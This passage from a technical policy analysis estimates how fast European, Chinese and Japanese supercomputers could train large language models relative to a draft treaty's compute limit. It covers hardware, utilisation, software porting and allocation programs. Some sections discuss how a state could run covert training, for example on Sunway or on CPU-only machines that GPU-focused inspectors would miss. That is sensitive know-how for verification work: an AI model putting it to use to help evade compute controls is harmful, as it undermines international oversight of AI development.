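| Brain-image models | JUPITER | 64 to 256 | 61 (image patches) | 0.3 million | 9.4 × 10²² |

A GPU-hour on LUMI here means one hour on a whole MI250X, which has less than 40% of a GH200's peak speed. Viking therefore used more than twice as many GPU-hours as the smaller Apertus model for a little over half the compute. All the LUMI runs are below the draft treaty's limit, which the whole of LUMI would reach in about 13 days at the same 20%.

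### What limited these runs

Europe's largest machine, JUPITER, could have trained a much larger model than Apertus. At 20–30% of its 23.3-exaflop peak, the whole machine would match the training compute of the larger Apertus model in 10 to 16 days and that of Llama 3.1 405B in two to three months. In a year, it could do 1.5 to 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The lower end of that range is safer, because no one has published a language-model run on close to 23,536 GH200s. Apertus's batch of 16.8 million tokens consisted of 4,096 texts. At 32 chips per copy of the model, the fewest on which the team could run it, 4,096 chips hold 128 copies, and each copy gets 32 texts per step. JUPITER would hold about 735 copies with five or six texts each. As on Frontier, the chips would then spend more of their time waiting for each other unless the model or batch grew.

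Hardware did not determine the size of Apertus, and data doesn't seem to have either. The team extended the training run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, even though it chose to exclude a good deal of text, including all websites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies. A state that ignored these opt-outs would have more text. Collecting the data did attract attention, however. When researchers at CSCS checked large numbers of websites for opt-outs, the traffic looked like an attack to outside internet providers, and CSCS risked having its addresses blocked.

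Machine time limited the training of Apertus on Alps. CSCS gave its machine-learning users about 1,500 of the system's 2,688 GH200 nodes, and these users also had other projects. CSCS's software lets staff move nodes between groups of users, which they did to help Apertus meet its deadline. At other times, higher-priority work took most of the system, and a storm interrupted its lake-water cooling. Even so, the larger Apertus model's 6 million GPU-hours were only about 6% of what Alps could provide in a year. On LUMI, Viking used less than a tenth of the machine's chips. Lucie, a French model, took about 5% of the yearly GPU time on part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). A government that wanted a larger run could order its centres to provide more time.

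Skilled staff would be harder to supply by order. The technical report lists 12 people for pre-training and 16 for infrastructure, though many probably worked on Apertus only part-time. The core of the project lasted about eight months, and the team did not have time to properly test learning rates for the largest model. This suggests that the earlier guess of five to ten specialists for a large run is low, at least for the first such run on a machine.

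CSCS also relied on engineers from Nvidia and HPE to trace faults in the driver and the network. A covert program would have to manage without those engineers, but it would not face all the same faults. The network fix is now part of the standard open-source software, and newer versions of Nvidia's driver and compiler library fix several of the other faults. A second team on a GH200 machine should need less time and fewer outside experts than the first.

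## Training on Sunway supercomputers

A team could reuse far less software on the new Sunway supercomputer, often called OceanLight, than on a GH200 machine, because OceanLight's Chinese processors run neither CUDA nor ROCm. Most of what outsiders know about the machine comes from papers by its users. One of these papers reported in 2022 that OceanLight could train models with up to 174 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But its peak 16-bit performance is only about a quarter of JUPITER's.

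### The machine

Published counts of the machine's nodes range from 102,400 to 107,520, but the difference matters little, since the 16-bit peak is 5.7 exaflops with the lowest count and 5.9 with the highest. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao et al., 2025) describes 102,400 nodes, each with one SW26010-Pro processor. Lockwood's *New Sunway* lists three other published counts: 107,520, 107,250 and 107,136. The network joins the nodes in groups of 256, called supernodes, so a count of the whole machine should be a multiple of 256, as 102,400 and 107,520 are. The 107,250 count is not, and is probably 107,520 with two digits swapped. The 107,136 count may leave out nodes that were not working.

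According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, the processor comes from a 14-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old. It has six core groups, each with one control core and 64 computing cores in an 8 × 8 grid. A computing core's vector unit holds 32 numbers of 16 bits, and can do a multiplication and an addition on each of them per clock cycle. At 2.25 GHz, the peak is

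6 × 64 cores × 64 operations × 2.25 × 10⁹ ≈ 55.3 × 10¹² operations per second

or 55.3 teraflops, compared with 13.8 in FP64. The sources disagree about 32-bit arithmetic. Lockwood found figures of 14 and 27.6 teraflops, and the lower one is probably right for neural networks. When Guo and colleagues switched part of a neural network from 32 to 16 bits, it ran 4.24 times as fast on Sunway but only 2.13 times as fast on Fugaku. Any part of a training program that has to stay in 32 bits therefore runs at about a quarter of the 16-bit speed.

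### How the hardware constrains training

Each computing core has 256 kilobytes of fast local memory. A GPU's caches automatically keep some data close to the arithmetic units, but on Sunway the programmer largely has to manage which data is kept there. A core group can do 9.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only 51.2 gigabytes per second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it must do about 180 operations for every byte it reads.

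A program that multiplies large matrices can reach 180 operations per byte by computing the result in square blocks. For a block *b* numbers wide, each step reads 2*b* numbers (4*b* bytes) and does 2*b*² operations, or *b*/2 operations per byte, so the block must be at least 360 numbers wide. With sums kept in 32 bits, a block that size takes up about half a megabyte, twice what one core can hold. The 64 cores therefore have to split the block between them and pass pieces of the input to each other while fetching the next pieces from main memory.

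The chip has features that make this easier. On its predecessor, the SW26010, a core could exchange data directly only with cores in the same row or column of the grid. *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021) reports that the new chip removes this restriction and can use part of the local memory as an ordinary cache. The difficulty is the amount of code that must be written by hand. Needing 180 operations per byte is not unusual, since the accelerators in CNIS, a newer Chinese machine, need about 260.

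Each node has 96 gigabytes of main memory, which *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) calls "relatively modest" for such a fast machine. At 16 bytes per parameter, one node has enough memory to train a model with 6 billion parameters. The whole machine has about 10 petabytes, more than four times as much as all of JUPITER's GPUs combined, so it has room for very large models but is too slow to train them.

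The network is fast within a supernode and much slower between supernodes. Each supernode's 256 nodes share 48 links to the next level, so if all the nodes send data out of their supernodes at once, each gets 19% of its normal bandwidth. A team could reduce the problem by keeping each copy of a model inside one supernode and adding up the copies' gradients there before sending anything out. A supernode's 24.6 terabytes of memory could hold a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters at most, and fewer once space is set aside for intermediate results.

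The number of nodes may be a worse problem than the links. A Sunway node has about one eighteenth of a GH200's peak 16-bit speed, so about 18 nodes would have to exchange data over a network to do work that one GH200 does internally. If all 107,520 nodes shared a batch of 16 million tokens, each would get about 150 tokens per step. On Frontier, each GCD would get about 210 tokens from the same batch, and a GCD has more than three times the peak speed of a Sunway node.

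### BaGuaLu

The 174 trillion parameters come from BaGuaLu, a training system developed by a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ma and Zhai's *BaGuaLu* reports that the system could train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 exaflop in mixed precision, and that it had the "capability" to train one with 174 trillion. The paper's summary gives no speed for the larger model. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* puts the machine at 96,000 nodes. This is presumably the number used in the test, since other teams have used more.

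BaGuaLu divides a model in several ways at once, which Ma and Zhai call "hybrid parallel strategies". For a mixture-of-experts model, the standard combination is:

1. Each node, or small group of nodes, holds different experts, so the machine stores each expert only once or a few times.
2. Every node has a copy of the layers that all tokens use, such as attention, and trains it with ordinary data parallelism.
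3. The nodes divide the optimizer state for the shared layers between them.
4. At each expert layer, a small part of the model called the gate chooses an expert for every token. The nodes send the tokens to the chosen experts and then get the results back.

A model with 174 trillion parameters would need about 2.8 petabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Spread evenly over 96,000 nodes, each node would hold 1.8 billion parameters in 29 gigabytes, which fits easily in its memory. If the parameters weren't split across nodes, every node would need all 2.8 petabytes.

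The exchange of tokens in the fourth step puts a heavy load on Sunway's network. 96,000 nodes form 375 supernodes. If the gate spread tokens evenly over experts on all of them, 374 of every 375 tokens would leave their supernode and cross the slower links between supernodes. Each expert layer requires this exchange in both directions on the forward pass, and again on the backward pass. A gate that preferred nearby experts would reduce the traffic but could make the model worse.

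The 16-bit peak of 96,000 nodes is 5.3 exaflops, so a speed of 1 exaflop is about 19% of peak. If that speed includes repeated work to save memory, as the published figures for Frontier do, the useful share is closer to 14%. Other programs on nearly the whole machine give some perspective:

| Program | Nodes | Speed (exaflops) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP benchmark | about 107,000 | over 5 | over 85% |
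| Flame simulation with neural networks | 98,304 | 1.19 | 21.8% |
| BaGuaLu, 14.5 trillion parameters | 96,000 | over 1 | about 19%, calculated |

The benchmark result, which Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2023, shows how fast the machine can run when programmers tune one regular calculation. They overlapped all communication with computation and avoided up to 60% of the traffic between chips. The flame simulation by Guo and colleagues is closer to ordinary AI work, but it involves no training. It runs small, already trained networks (the main one has about 19 million parameters) to predict chemical reactions in a rocket engine, and solves the gas flow equations by conventional means.

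In the flame simulation, the neural networks spent 48% of their running time on GELU, a step that in theory needs little arithmetic. GELU is an activation function, a simple curve applied to the numbers that pass between layers, and many language models also use it. Its usual formula includes a hyperbolic tangent, and Sunway has no special hardware for such functions. Guo and colleagues replaced the formula with a table of precomputed values for inputs between −3 and 3, outside which the curve is almost straight. With the table, 16-bit arithmetic and better use of local memory, the networks ran 6.9 times as fast and reached 40% of peak in a smaller test. A language model would need similar treatment for GELU and for softmax, the step in attention that uses exponentials.

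A range of 10–20% seems fair for training a language model on the whole machine. The upper end is close to BaGuaLu's published speed. The lower end allows for repeated work and for the failures and restarts of a long run, which reduced Apertus from about 30% to 20%. Sunway's software has improved since 2022, so a well-prepared team might beat this range, especially with a dense model that fits inside a supernode. At 10–20%, the whole machine would reach the draft treaty's limit in 10 to 20 days and match Llama 3.1 405B in one to two years.

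### Why the parameter count overstates the result

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases its parameter count but barely changes the work per token, because each token uses only some of the experts. For example, a model with 10 billion shared parameters and 1,000 experts of a billion parameters each has just over a trillion parameters, but a token that uses one expert passes through only 11 billion. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to those 11 billion.

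The parameter count mostly reflects how much memory a machine has. At 16 bytes per parameter, Frontier's GPUs have enough memory for about 300 trillion parameters, so Frontier could in principle also hold BaGuaLu's largest model. This doesn't show that Frontier could train a useful model of that size.

Training all those parameters properly would take far more computation than either machine can do. If the model with 174 trillion parameters were dense, each token would take about 10¹⁵ operations, and training on a trillion tokens would take 33 years at 1 exaflop. Using few experts per token makes the run short enough, but each expert is then trained on very little text. If each of the 96,000 nodes held its own experts and each token used those of a single node, the 1.8 billion parameters on each node would be trained on only about 10 million of the trillion tokens. One of the European Commission's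 examples, a model with a third as many parameters as one node would hold, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Like the ten-step test on Frontier, BaGuaLu's published results show only what the system could train, and its project page lists no finished model or weights. Press coverage often missed this. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, while The Decoder wrote more carefully that BaGuaLu could soon be used to train such models.

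### Sunway's training software

Sunway programmers use MPI to exchange data between core groups and a library called athread to divide work among each group's 64 computing cores. AI frameworks have to be built on these. *swCaffe* (2019) describes one that Chinese researchers built for the older Sunway TaihuLight. That machine's cores had only 64 kilobytes of local memory each, a quarter of what the new ones have, and programmers had to control all of it explicitly. The new chip now also has a system that accepts programs written for TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch.

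*2¹²⁹⁶ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022), a paper by physicists who used the new machine, reports great improvements in its software for AI applications, along with optimized versions of the standard mathematical libraries. The physicists used neural networks to represent the states of quantum systems, which involves a form of training, but not training language models on text.

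More recent work deals with problems specific to large models. According to *SwFormer*, programs can treat each core group as a separate small computer or combine several groups in a shared-memory mode. A single group has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with only about a billion parameters, so large models benefit from the shared mode. But most of the fast kernels were written for single groups. SwFormer cuts each operation into small tiles that these kernels can handle, tests in advance which tile sizes run fastest, and schedules the tiles across the groups. For matrix multiplication, it merges small tiles into larger ones. A new attention kernel lets several groups work together by signalling each other when data are ready.

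Sunway's developers have also built a separate AI accelerator card, which has four core groups joined in a ring. Zhao, Gu and colleagues found in *SW-IntraCC* that the memory of each group and communication inside the card limited the training of large models. By letting the groups share memory, they gave each one access to up to four times as much and made two common exchanges of data 2.15 times as efficient. Running communication and computation at the same time improved communication performance by another 59%. The work suggests that OceanLight's processor is no longer the best Sunway chip for training, but it does not show how many cards exist or whether anyone has built a large machine from them.

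Few people know Sunway well, which may limit a large training run more than missing software does. *CodegenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write fast code, includes 20 common kernels for the older SW26010 because so little code and documentation for Sunway is public. AI agents like those that ported Meta's kernels to AMD chips would have few examples to learn from unless the Chinese developers gave them internal manuals and code. But a covert program on Sunway would not need help from Nvidia, AMD or HPE. The people who designed the chips and wrote the libraries all work in China, many at state institutes, so no foreign supplier would learn of the run from a request for support.

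### Finished models

No one appears to have published a language model that was demonstrably trained to completion on OceanLight. The closest candidate is WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters. According to PingWest, its developers drew on China's supercomputing clusters, and some also worked on national supercomputing projects. The developers wrote FastMoE, software that let them train mixture-of-experts models on supercomputers as well as on GPUs. This makes it plausible that some of the training ran on a Sunway machine, but it doesn't establish which machine produced the final weights or how much of the training that machine did.

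WuDao 2.0 was probably a modest training run by today's standards, even if OceanLight did all of it. Eye on AI (2022), a podcast that interviewed the project's leader, Tang Jie, describes the model as sparse and trained on 4.9 terabytes of text and images. If all of this were text, it would be about 1.2 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. One pass through the data would take more than 10²⁴ operations only if the model used more than about 140 billion parameters, or 8% of its total, for each token. Sparse models with many experts often use a smaller share.

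The lack of published models is some evidence that open research on the machine hasn't produced a competitive language model. Its users do publish, including results from runs on almost every node, such as the flame simulation, and a university team that had trained such a model would have had good reason to say so. Chinese researchers with large training jobs may prefer newer machines. For example, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training models of atomic forces on the entire CNIS and LineShine supercomputers.

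The lack of public reports is almost no evidence against secret training. A military or intelligence project would not publish, a company could release a model without naming the machine that trained it, and a model's weights don't normally reveal which chips were used. BaGuaLu showed in 2022 that the machine could run the calculations needed for training at about an exaflop. At that speed, a run would pass the draft treaty's limit in 12 days.

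## Training on LineShine, CNIS and Fugaku

China's two newer exascale machines are easier to program for AI than OceanLight. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has Arm processors, and CNIS (the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer) has accelerators that accept software written for AMD's chips. PyTorch runs on both. Researchers have published training speeds for runs that used all or most of each machine, but none of those runs trained a language model. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, also has Arm processors, and a Japanese team used part of it to train a language model to completion.

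### LineShine's processor

LineShine has no GPUs. Each node holds two LX2 processors, and each LX2 has 304 Arm cores on two dies. Every core has a matrix unit, which takes two short lists of numbers and multiplies each number in the first by each number in the second. In FP64 the lists have eight numbers each, so the unit does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. At 1.55 GHz, the clock speed that Glenn K. Lockwood lists, the processor's FP64 peak is

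304 cores × 128 operations × 1.55 × 10⁹ ≈ 60.3 × 10¹² operations per second

or 60.3 teraflops. The 16-bit peak is four times as high, about 241 teraflops. The matrix units also handle INT8 but have no reported FP8 mode.

An LX2 draws 690 watts, according to Dongarra. Nvidia's H100 draws about the same and has four times the 16-bit speed. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, compared with 36 for El Capitan, which has four times LineShine's 16-bit peak.

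The processor has 32 GB of fast memory in its package, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, and 256 GB of ordinary memory (DDR) outside it. Hackaday's *LineShine Is Fastest Supercomputer At Over 2 Exaflops* (2026) gives 4 GB and 32 GB, but those are the amounts for one of the chip's eight clusters of 38 cores. To keep its matrix units busy, an LX2 has to do about 60 operations for each byte it reads from fast memory, a third as many as Sunway's processor. It has to do nearly 1,000 for each byte it reads from ordinary memory, which supplies each die with about 125 gigabytes per second. Programs therefore need to copy data into the fast memory before working on it. At 16 bytes per parameter, a node's fast memory can hold a model with 4 billion parameters, and both kinds of memory together can hold one with 36 billion.

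Published node counts for LineShine differ. The two training studies below used 20,480 nodes, which they describe as the full machine. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on brain simulation, gives 22,680, which matches the TOP500 core count. Lockwood infers 23,552 from a network diagram. These counts imply a 16-bit peak of 9.8, 10.9 and 11.4 exaflops respectively. LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, is an author of both training studies and *CerebroSim*, so the lowest count is probably not a mistake. The training studies appeared a few months before *CerebroSim*, and the machine may have grown in between. The best-supported count for the current machine is 22,680.

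The maker of the LX2 is also uncertain. Dongarra's report doesn't specify the maker or the manufacturing process. Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, credits Huawei. So does the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*, but it also gives the machine 2.4 million cores, when 20,480 nodes have 12.45 million. The software is better evidence. Lockwood lists a communication library from Huawei and a mathematical library that Huawei develops for Kunpeng, its own line of Arm server chips. These libraries are consistent with a Huawei design but don't prove it, because another company's Arm chip could run them too. Knowing the maker would help analysts estimate how many more of these processors China can produce.

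### A satellite-image model on LineShine

The best evidence about 16-bit training on LineShine comes from a model for satellite images. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, describe a transformer with 6.3 billion parameters that learns to rebuild pictures of the Earth from heavily compressed versions. It trained in BF16 on 20,480 nodes at a sustained 1.54 exaflops. The paper also gives a peak of 2.16 exaflops, which counts only the time spent on the model's own calculations and leaves out communication and the reading of data. The team puts each node's 16-bit peak at 480 teraflops, so the nodes together have a peak of

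20,480 × 480 × 10¹² ≈ 9.83 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

The sustained speed is 15.7% of this, and the higher figure is 22% of it. Only the 15.7% is comparable with the utilisation figures for other machines.

Repeated calculations, known as recomputation, do not seem to have inflated the result. Each training step covered 252 million tokens, which are small pieces of images. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a step needs 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The team's single-node and scaling results imply that a step took about 6.6 seconds. At 1.54 exaflops, that is 1.01 × 10¹⁹ operations, only 6% more than the rule gives, whereas recomputation would have added about a third.

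The tests were very short. To measure each speed, the team ran 20 steps and averaged the last ten. The paper also reports a 50-step run on the full machine, starting from a partly trained model. It must have lasted five or six minutes and used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, a two-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit. Zhang and colleagues say that the large batch improved training, because a run on four nodes had not reached the same error after more than 5,000 steps. But if each node handled the same amount of data per step in both runs, the four nodes had seen only about as many tokens in 5,000 steps as the full machine sees in one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether such large batches use data well.

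The team had to write much of its own software to get this speed. On a single node, its changes made a training step ten times as fast:

| Software | Time per step (seconds) | Share of 16-bit peak (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's standard mathematical library | 51.3 | 2% |
| + better use of the fast memory | 26.3 | 4% |
| + new kernels for the matrix and vector units | 7.7 | 13% |
| + faster communication | 6.1 | 17% |
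| + a separate thread for PyTorch's preparatory work | 5.0 | 21% |

The last change moved PyTorch's preparation for each operation, allocating memory and choosing a kernel, to its own thread. On a GPU machine, the CPU can do this while the GPU computes. LineShine has only CPUs, so the same processor does both. The change cut the overhead from 24% of the time to 2%.

A program's speed also depends heavily on where it keeps its data. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 gigabytes per second when a cluster read its own fast memory, 170 from the chip's other die, and 45 from the node's other processor. They therefore ran a separate process on each cluster. The four clusters of a die worked on different parts of the same image and exchanged results through shared memory.

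Most of the slowdown occurred inside the nodes. Communication and data reading took about 29% of the time on the full machine, but even without them the processors would have reached only 22% of peak. Each node has 200 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth. Relative to 16-bit speed, that is about 16 times as much as a GH200 has on Alps. Lockwood estimates that bandwidth falls by a factor of nearly eight towards the top level of the network, which would still leave LineShine with about twice as much, on the same measure, as a GH200's own connection provides.

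As with AERIS on Aurora, a language model would probably run more slowly because its batch would be smaller. Each node processed about 12,300 tokens per step in this test, but would get only about 700 from a batch of 16 million tokens. A full training run would also have to last for weeks. Better kernels could make up for some of this, so 10–20% seems a fair range for language-model training on LineShine.

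### A model of atomic forces on LineShine and CNIS

A second team trained MatRIS-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The force on an atom depends on how the energy changes when the atom moves, so the model calculates forces by differentiating its own energy prediction. Training then has to differentiate again, which about doubles the computation and the memory needed. The forces also have to be very accurate, so the team used FP32 arithmetic. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gives these speeds for the largest version, which has 11.5 billion parameters and uses 2.9 billion of them at a time:

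| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20,480 | 5,632 |
| FP32 peak, calculated (exaflops) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed during training (exaflops) | 1.20, 24% of peak | 1.05, 36% of peak |
| Speed including start-up (exaflops) | 1.03, 21% | 0.76, 26% |
| Speed during training, batch not enlarged (exaflops) | 0.67, 14% | 0.60, 20% |

Start-up lowers the averages because the tests were short. The program took 24 minutes to start on LineShine and 18 on CNIS, and the 1,000 training steps then took about two and a half hours on LineShine and 47 minutes on CNIS. In a run of several weeks, start-up would matter only if the job kept failing. If it failed every four hours, 24-minute restarts would take up about a tenth of the time.

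The bottom row is a better guide to training language models, because their batches cannot grow indefinitely. When the team kept the batch the same and went from an eighth of each machine to all of it, each chip ran at about half its earlier speed. The faster results needed bigger batches, up to about 15,000 atomic structures on LineShine. The team tested how batch size affects accuracy only up to 4,096 structures, on 1% of the data. In that test, the model's final energy error was less than 10% higher than with a batch of 512.

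To reach these speeds on LineShine, the team had to imitate a feature of GPUs. A GPU program can queue calculations and data transfers separately, and the chip works on both at once. PyTorch has no equivalent for CPUs, so the team divided each cluster's 38 cores into 32 for computing, five for communication and one for the operating system. While the communication cores combine results with other nodes, the computing cores can continue with the next part of the model. Reserving the other six cores takes 16% of the matrix units away from computing. The team found that 32 cores were enough to use all the memory bandwidth, so operations limited by that bandwidth are not slowed. A language model spends more of its time on large matrix multiplications, so losing those units would slow it more.

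The team also moved data between the two kinds of memory in stages. For a matrix multiplication:

1. A copying engine on the chip moves the inputs and the weights from ordinary memory into fast memory.
2. The cores multiply them there. Meanwhile, the copying engine fetches the data for the next layer.
3. The copying engine moves the result back to ordinary memory.

Large transfers ran up to 1.4 times as fast this way as when the cores copied the data themselves. All the optimizations together made the largest model train five times as fast on LineShine and 2.9 times as fast on CNIS.

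An analyst cannot use these percentages as 16-bit utilisation. An LX2 is twice as fast in 16 bits as in FP32, while a CNIS accelerator is seven times as fast (470 teraflops compared with 65.5). Suppose the same model could train in 16 bits, and that everything except arithmetic took half as long because the numbers are half the size. On LineShine the arithmetic would also take half as long, so utilisation would stay at 24%. On CNIS, arithmetic at full speed accounts for 36 seconds of every 100. Those 36 seconds would shrink to 5 and the other 64 to 32, so utilisation would fall to 5/37, or about 13%. An ordinary language model might do better, since it has fewer of the irregular memory accesses that slow down a model of atoms.

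The team trained only the smallest version of MatRIS-MoE to completion and used the two larger ones for speed tests. The paper's claim to cut the training of such models from weeks to hours is therefore a projection for the larger versions. The smallest version has 1.1 billion parameters and uses 190 million at a time. If it needs as many operations per active parameter as the largest, one pass through the training data takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the draft treaty's limit.

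### How much CNIS adds

CNIS has no TOP500 entry, but the MatRIS-MoE paper describes its hardware. Each of the 5,632 nodes has eight accelerators, so the machine's 16-bit peak is

5,632 × 8 × 470 × 10¹² ≈ 2.12 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

or 21.2 exaflops, about 21,400 H100-equivalents. This is nearly twice LineShine's peak and about nine tenths of JUPITER's.

The hardware looks well suited to language models. Each accelerator has 64 GB of fast memory, the same as a GCD on Frontier, and about twice as much network bandwidth per unit of 16-bit speed as a GH200 on Alps. The paper doesn't name the maker of the accelerators, but it describes the software as compatible with ROCm and RCCL. So a team could start from the AMD versions of Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and FlashAttention, though it would probably have to retune the kernels.

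CNIS may be larger than this, or there may be a larger related machine. OhmyNews' *데이터센터, 승부는 GPU가 아니라 시스템 역량* describes Sugon 8000, a machine in Zhengzhou that also combines CPUs and GPUs. Chinese researchers used it together with LineShine for a prize-winning chemistry calculation. A photo caption in the article mentions 100,000 accelerator cards, compared with CNIS's 45,056. If Sugon 8000 and CNIS are the same machine, either it has been expanded or the MatRIS-MoE team had access to only some of its nodes, and the 21.2 exaflops figure is too low.

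No one appears to have published a 16-bit training speed for CNIS. Frontier is probably the closest comparison because of its software, but the only large training result from CNIS is in FP32. A range of 10–25% allows for this uncertainty.

### Fugaku

Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter language model, is an earlier example of training on CPUs alone. Its developers, who included RIKEN, Fujitsu and several Japanese universities, released it in May 2024. They trained it on about 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese, using 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of the draft treaty's limit.

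Fugaku's A64FX processor is much less suited to training than the LX2. It has 48 cores, no matrix units and no BF16 support, and it would take 18 of them to match one LX2's peak 16-bit speed. Each node has one processor and 32 GB of memory. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 208 GB, so the team that trained one on Fugaku had to split each copy of the model over at least seven nodes. The team also ported Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to Fugaku, and made matrix multiplication six times as fast and communication three times as fast.

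Zhang and colleagues list another training run on A64FX chips, for a small cosmology model. It ran at about 2.2 petaflops on 16,384 processors, which they give as 2% of peak. They must mean the FP32 peak, because the run reached only 1% of the 16-bit peak. The model had 7 million parameters, which makes it a poor test of such a large machine, and a well-tuned language model should reach a higher share of peak. A range of 2–10% for Fugaku is little more than a guess.

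With these ranges, the whole machines would need the following times:

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Utilisation | Useful speed (exaflops) | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 10.9 | 10–20% | 1.1–2.2 | 5–11 days | 7–13 months |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 10–25% | 2.1–5.3 | 2–5 days | 3–7 months |
| Fugaku | 2.1 | 2–10% | 0.04–0.2 | 2–9 months | 6–29 years |

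### Can CPUs replace GPUs?

LineShine has revived an argument about whether supercomputers need GPUs. GPUs provide more than 99% of El Capitan's performance, according to slides from a course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026). In June 2026, Dongarra and two other supercomputing researchers, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, circulated *Do We Still Need GPUs?*, a paper on whether CPUs with matrix units could do the work of GPUs. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lists a nine-page version and a longer one from July. The longer version adds evidence from Fugaku and the LX2, in a part led by Matsuoka, who heads the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku.

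Dongarra argues for the CPU design in his report on LineShine because scientific programs increasingly mix simulation with AI, and matrix units inside the CPU let the same processor run both without a separate accelerator. Zhang and colleagues add that CPUs are good at preparing data, managing memory and coordinating complicated programs. These are real advantages for science, but some of them don't require a CPU-only machine. The GH200 and the MI300A also include CPU cores, and they have about four times the LX2's 16-bit speed.

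Energy use is the main counterargument. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* argues that CPU-only systems are usually less efficient, and that China chose this design because of American export bans. The training results support the efficiency claim. In the satellite-image run, each LX2 delivered about 38 useful teraflops for up to 690 watts. The GH200s that trained Apertus each delivered 304 teraflops for about 560 watts, which is roughly ten times as many operations per watt.

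That gap alone does not show whether the CPU design is at fault. The LX2's software is new, and if improvements raised utilisation to 30%, the gap would fall to about a factor of five. A less advanced manufacturing process may explain some of the rest. But the LX2 also gives less of its capacity to low-precision arithmetic than a chip designed for AI, which better software cannot change. RIKEN has chosen Nvidia GPUs alongside Fujitsu's CPUs for Fugaku's successor.

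*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite: running scientific programs on AI chips by replacing each FP64 matrix multiplication with many FP8 ones. The program splits each number into several small remainders, which the FP8 units can multiply quickly. These units are so much faster than the chip's memory that the extra multiplications add almost no time. The splitting does take time, and the paper calls this overhead "the pivotal open constant". If the method works well in practice, governments could buy ordinary AI machines for their simulations, and national supercomputers would have far more training capacity for the same scientific performance.

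Energy efficiency would matter less to a covert program than to a commercial one, and LineShine's owner already supplies it with 42 megawatts. The CPU design also makes verification harder. A country that can make processors like the LX2 can build a machine for large training runs without any GPUs, and inspectors who tracked only GPUs would miss it.

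## How much machine time a training run can get

The training times given so far for whole machines assume that a run uses every node without interruption. On a shared machine, a research team wins a fixed number of node-hours (one node for one hour), uses them in jobs of limited length, and loses some to failures. A government that owns the machine could drop most of these limits, but the hardware would fail just as often.

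### Winning an award

The US Department of Energy (DOE) distributes most of the time on Frontier and Aurora through two programs, INCITE and ALCC. INCITE is the larger, with up to 60% of the available time on each machine. For 2027, it expects to award 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per project on either machine, for one to three years. Applicants who want more have to discuss it with the program's managers. Researchers from any country may apply. An international panel judges the science, and the computing centres check that the software is ready. Proposals for 2027 were due in June 2026 and the awards come out in November, so a team waits about half a year to start computing.

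Competition for time is strong but not overwhelming. OLCF (2026) reports 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total, and 75 awards. One nuclear physics project received a million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine, according to INCITE (2026).

ALCC favours projects that serve the DOE's own mission. It gets 10–30% of each machine's time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). For 2026–27, DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates ALCC's share at 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. The year before, the DOE gave 56 projects over 38 million node-hours, an average of about 680,000 each (Department of Energy, 2025). ALCC also takes back some unused hours in November and March, so a team that spends half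 a year porting its software may lose part of its award.

The directors of the two centres distribute the remaining 10–30% at their discretion. Teams can ask for this time throughout the year, and INCITE recommends using it to port software and measure its speed before submitting a full proposal.

These awards are large by the standard of the draft treaty. A Frontier node has four MI250Xs, so at 20% utilisation, the single figure suggested earlier, one node-hour gives

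4 × 383 × 10¹² × 0.20 × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

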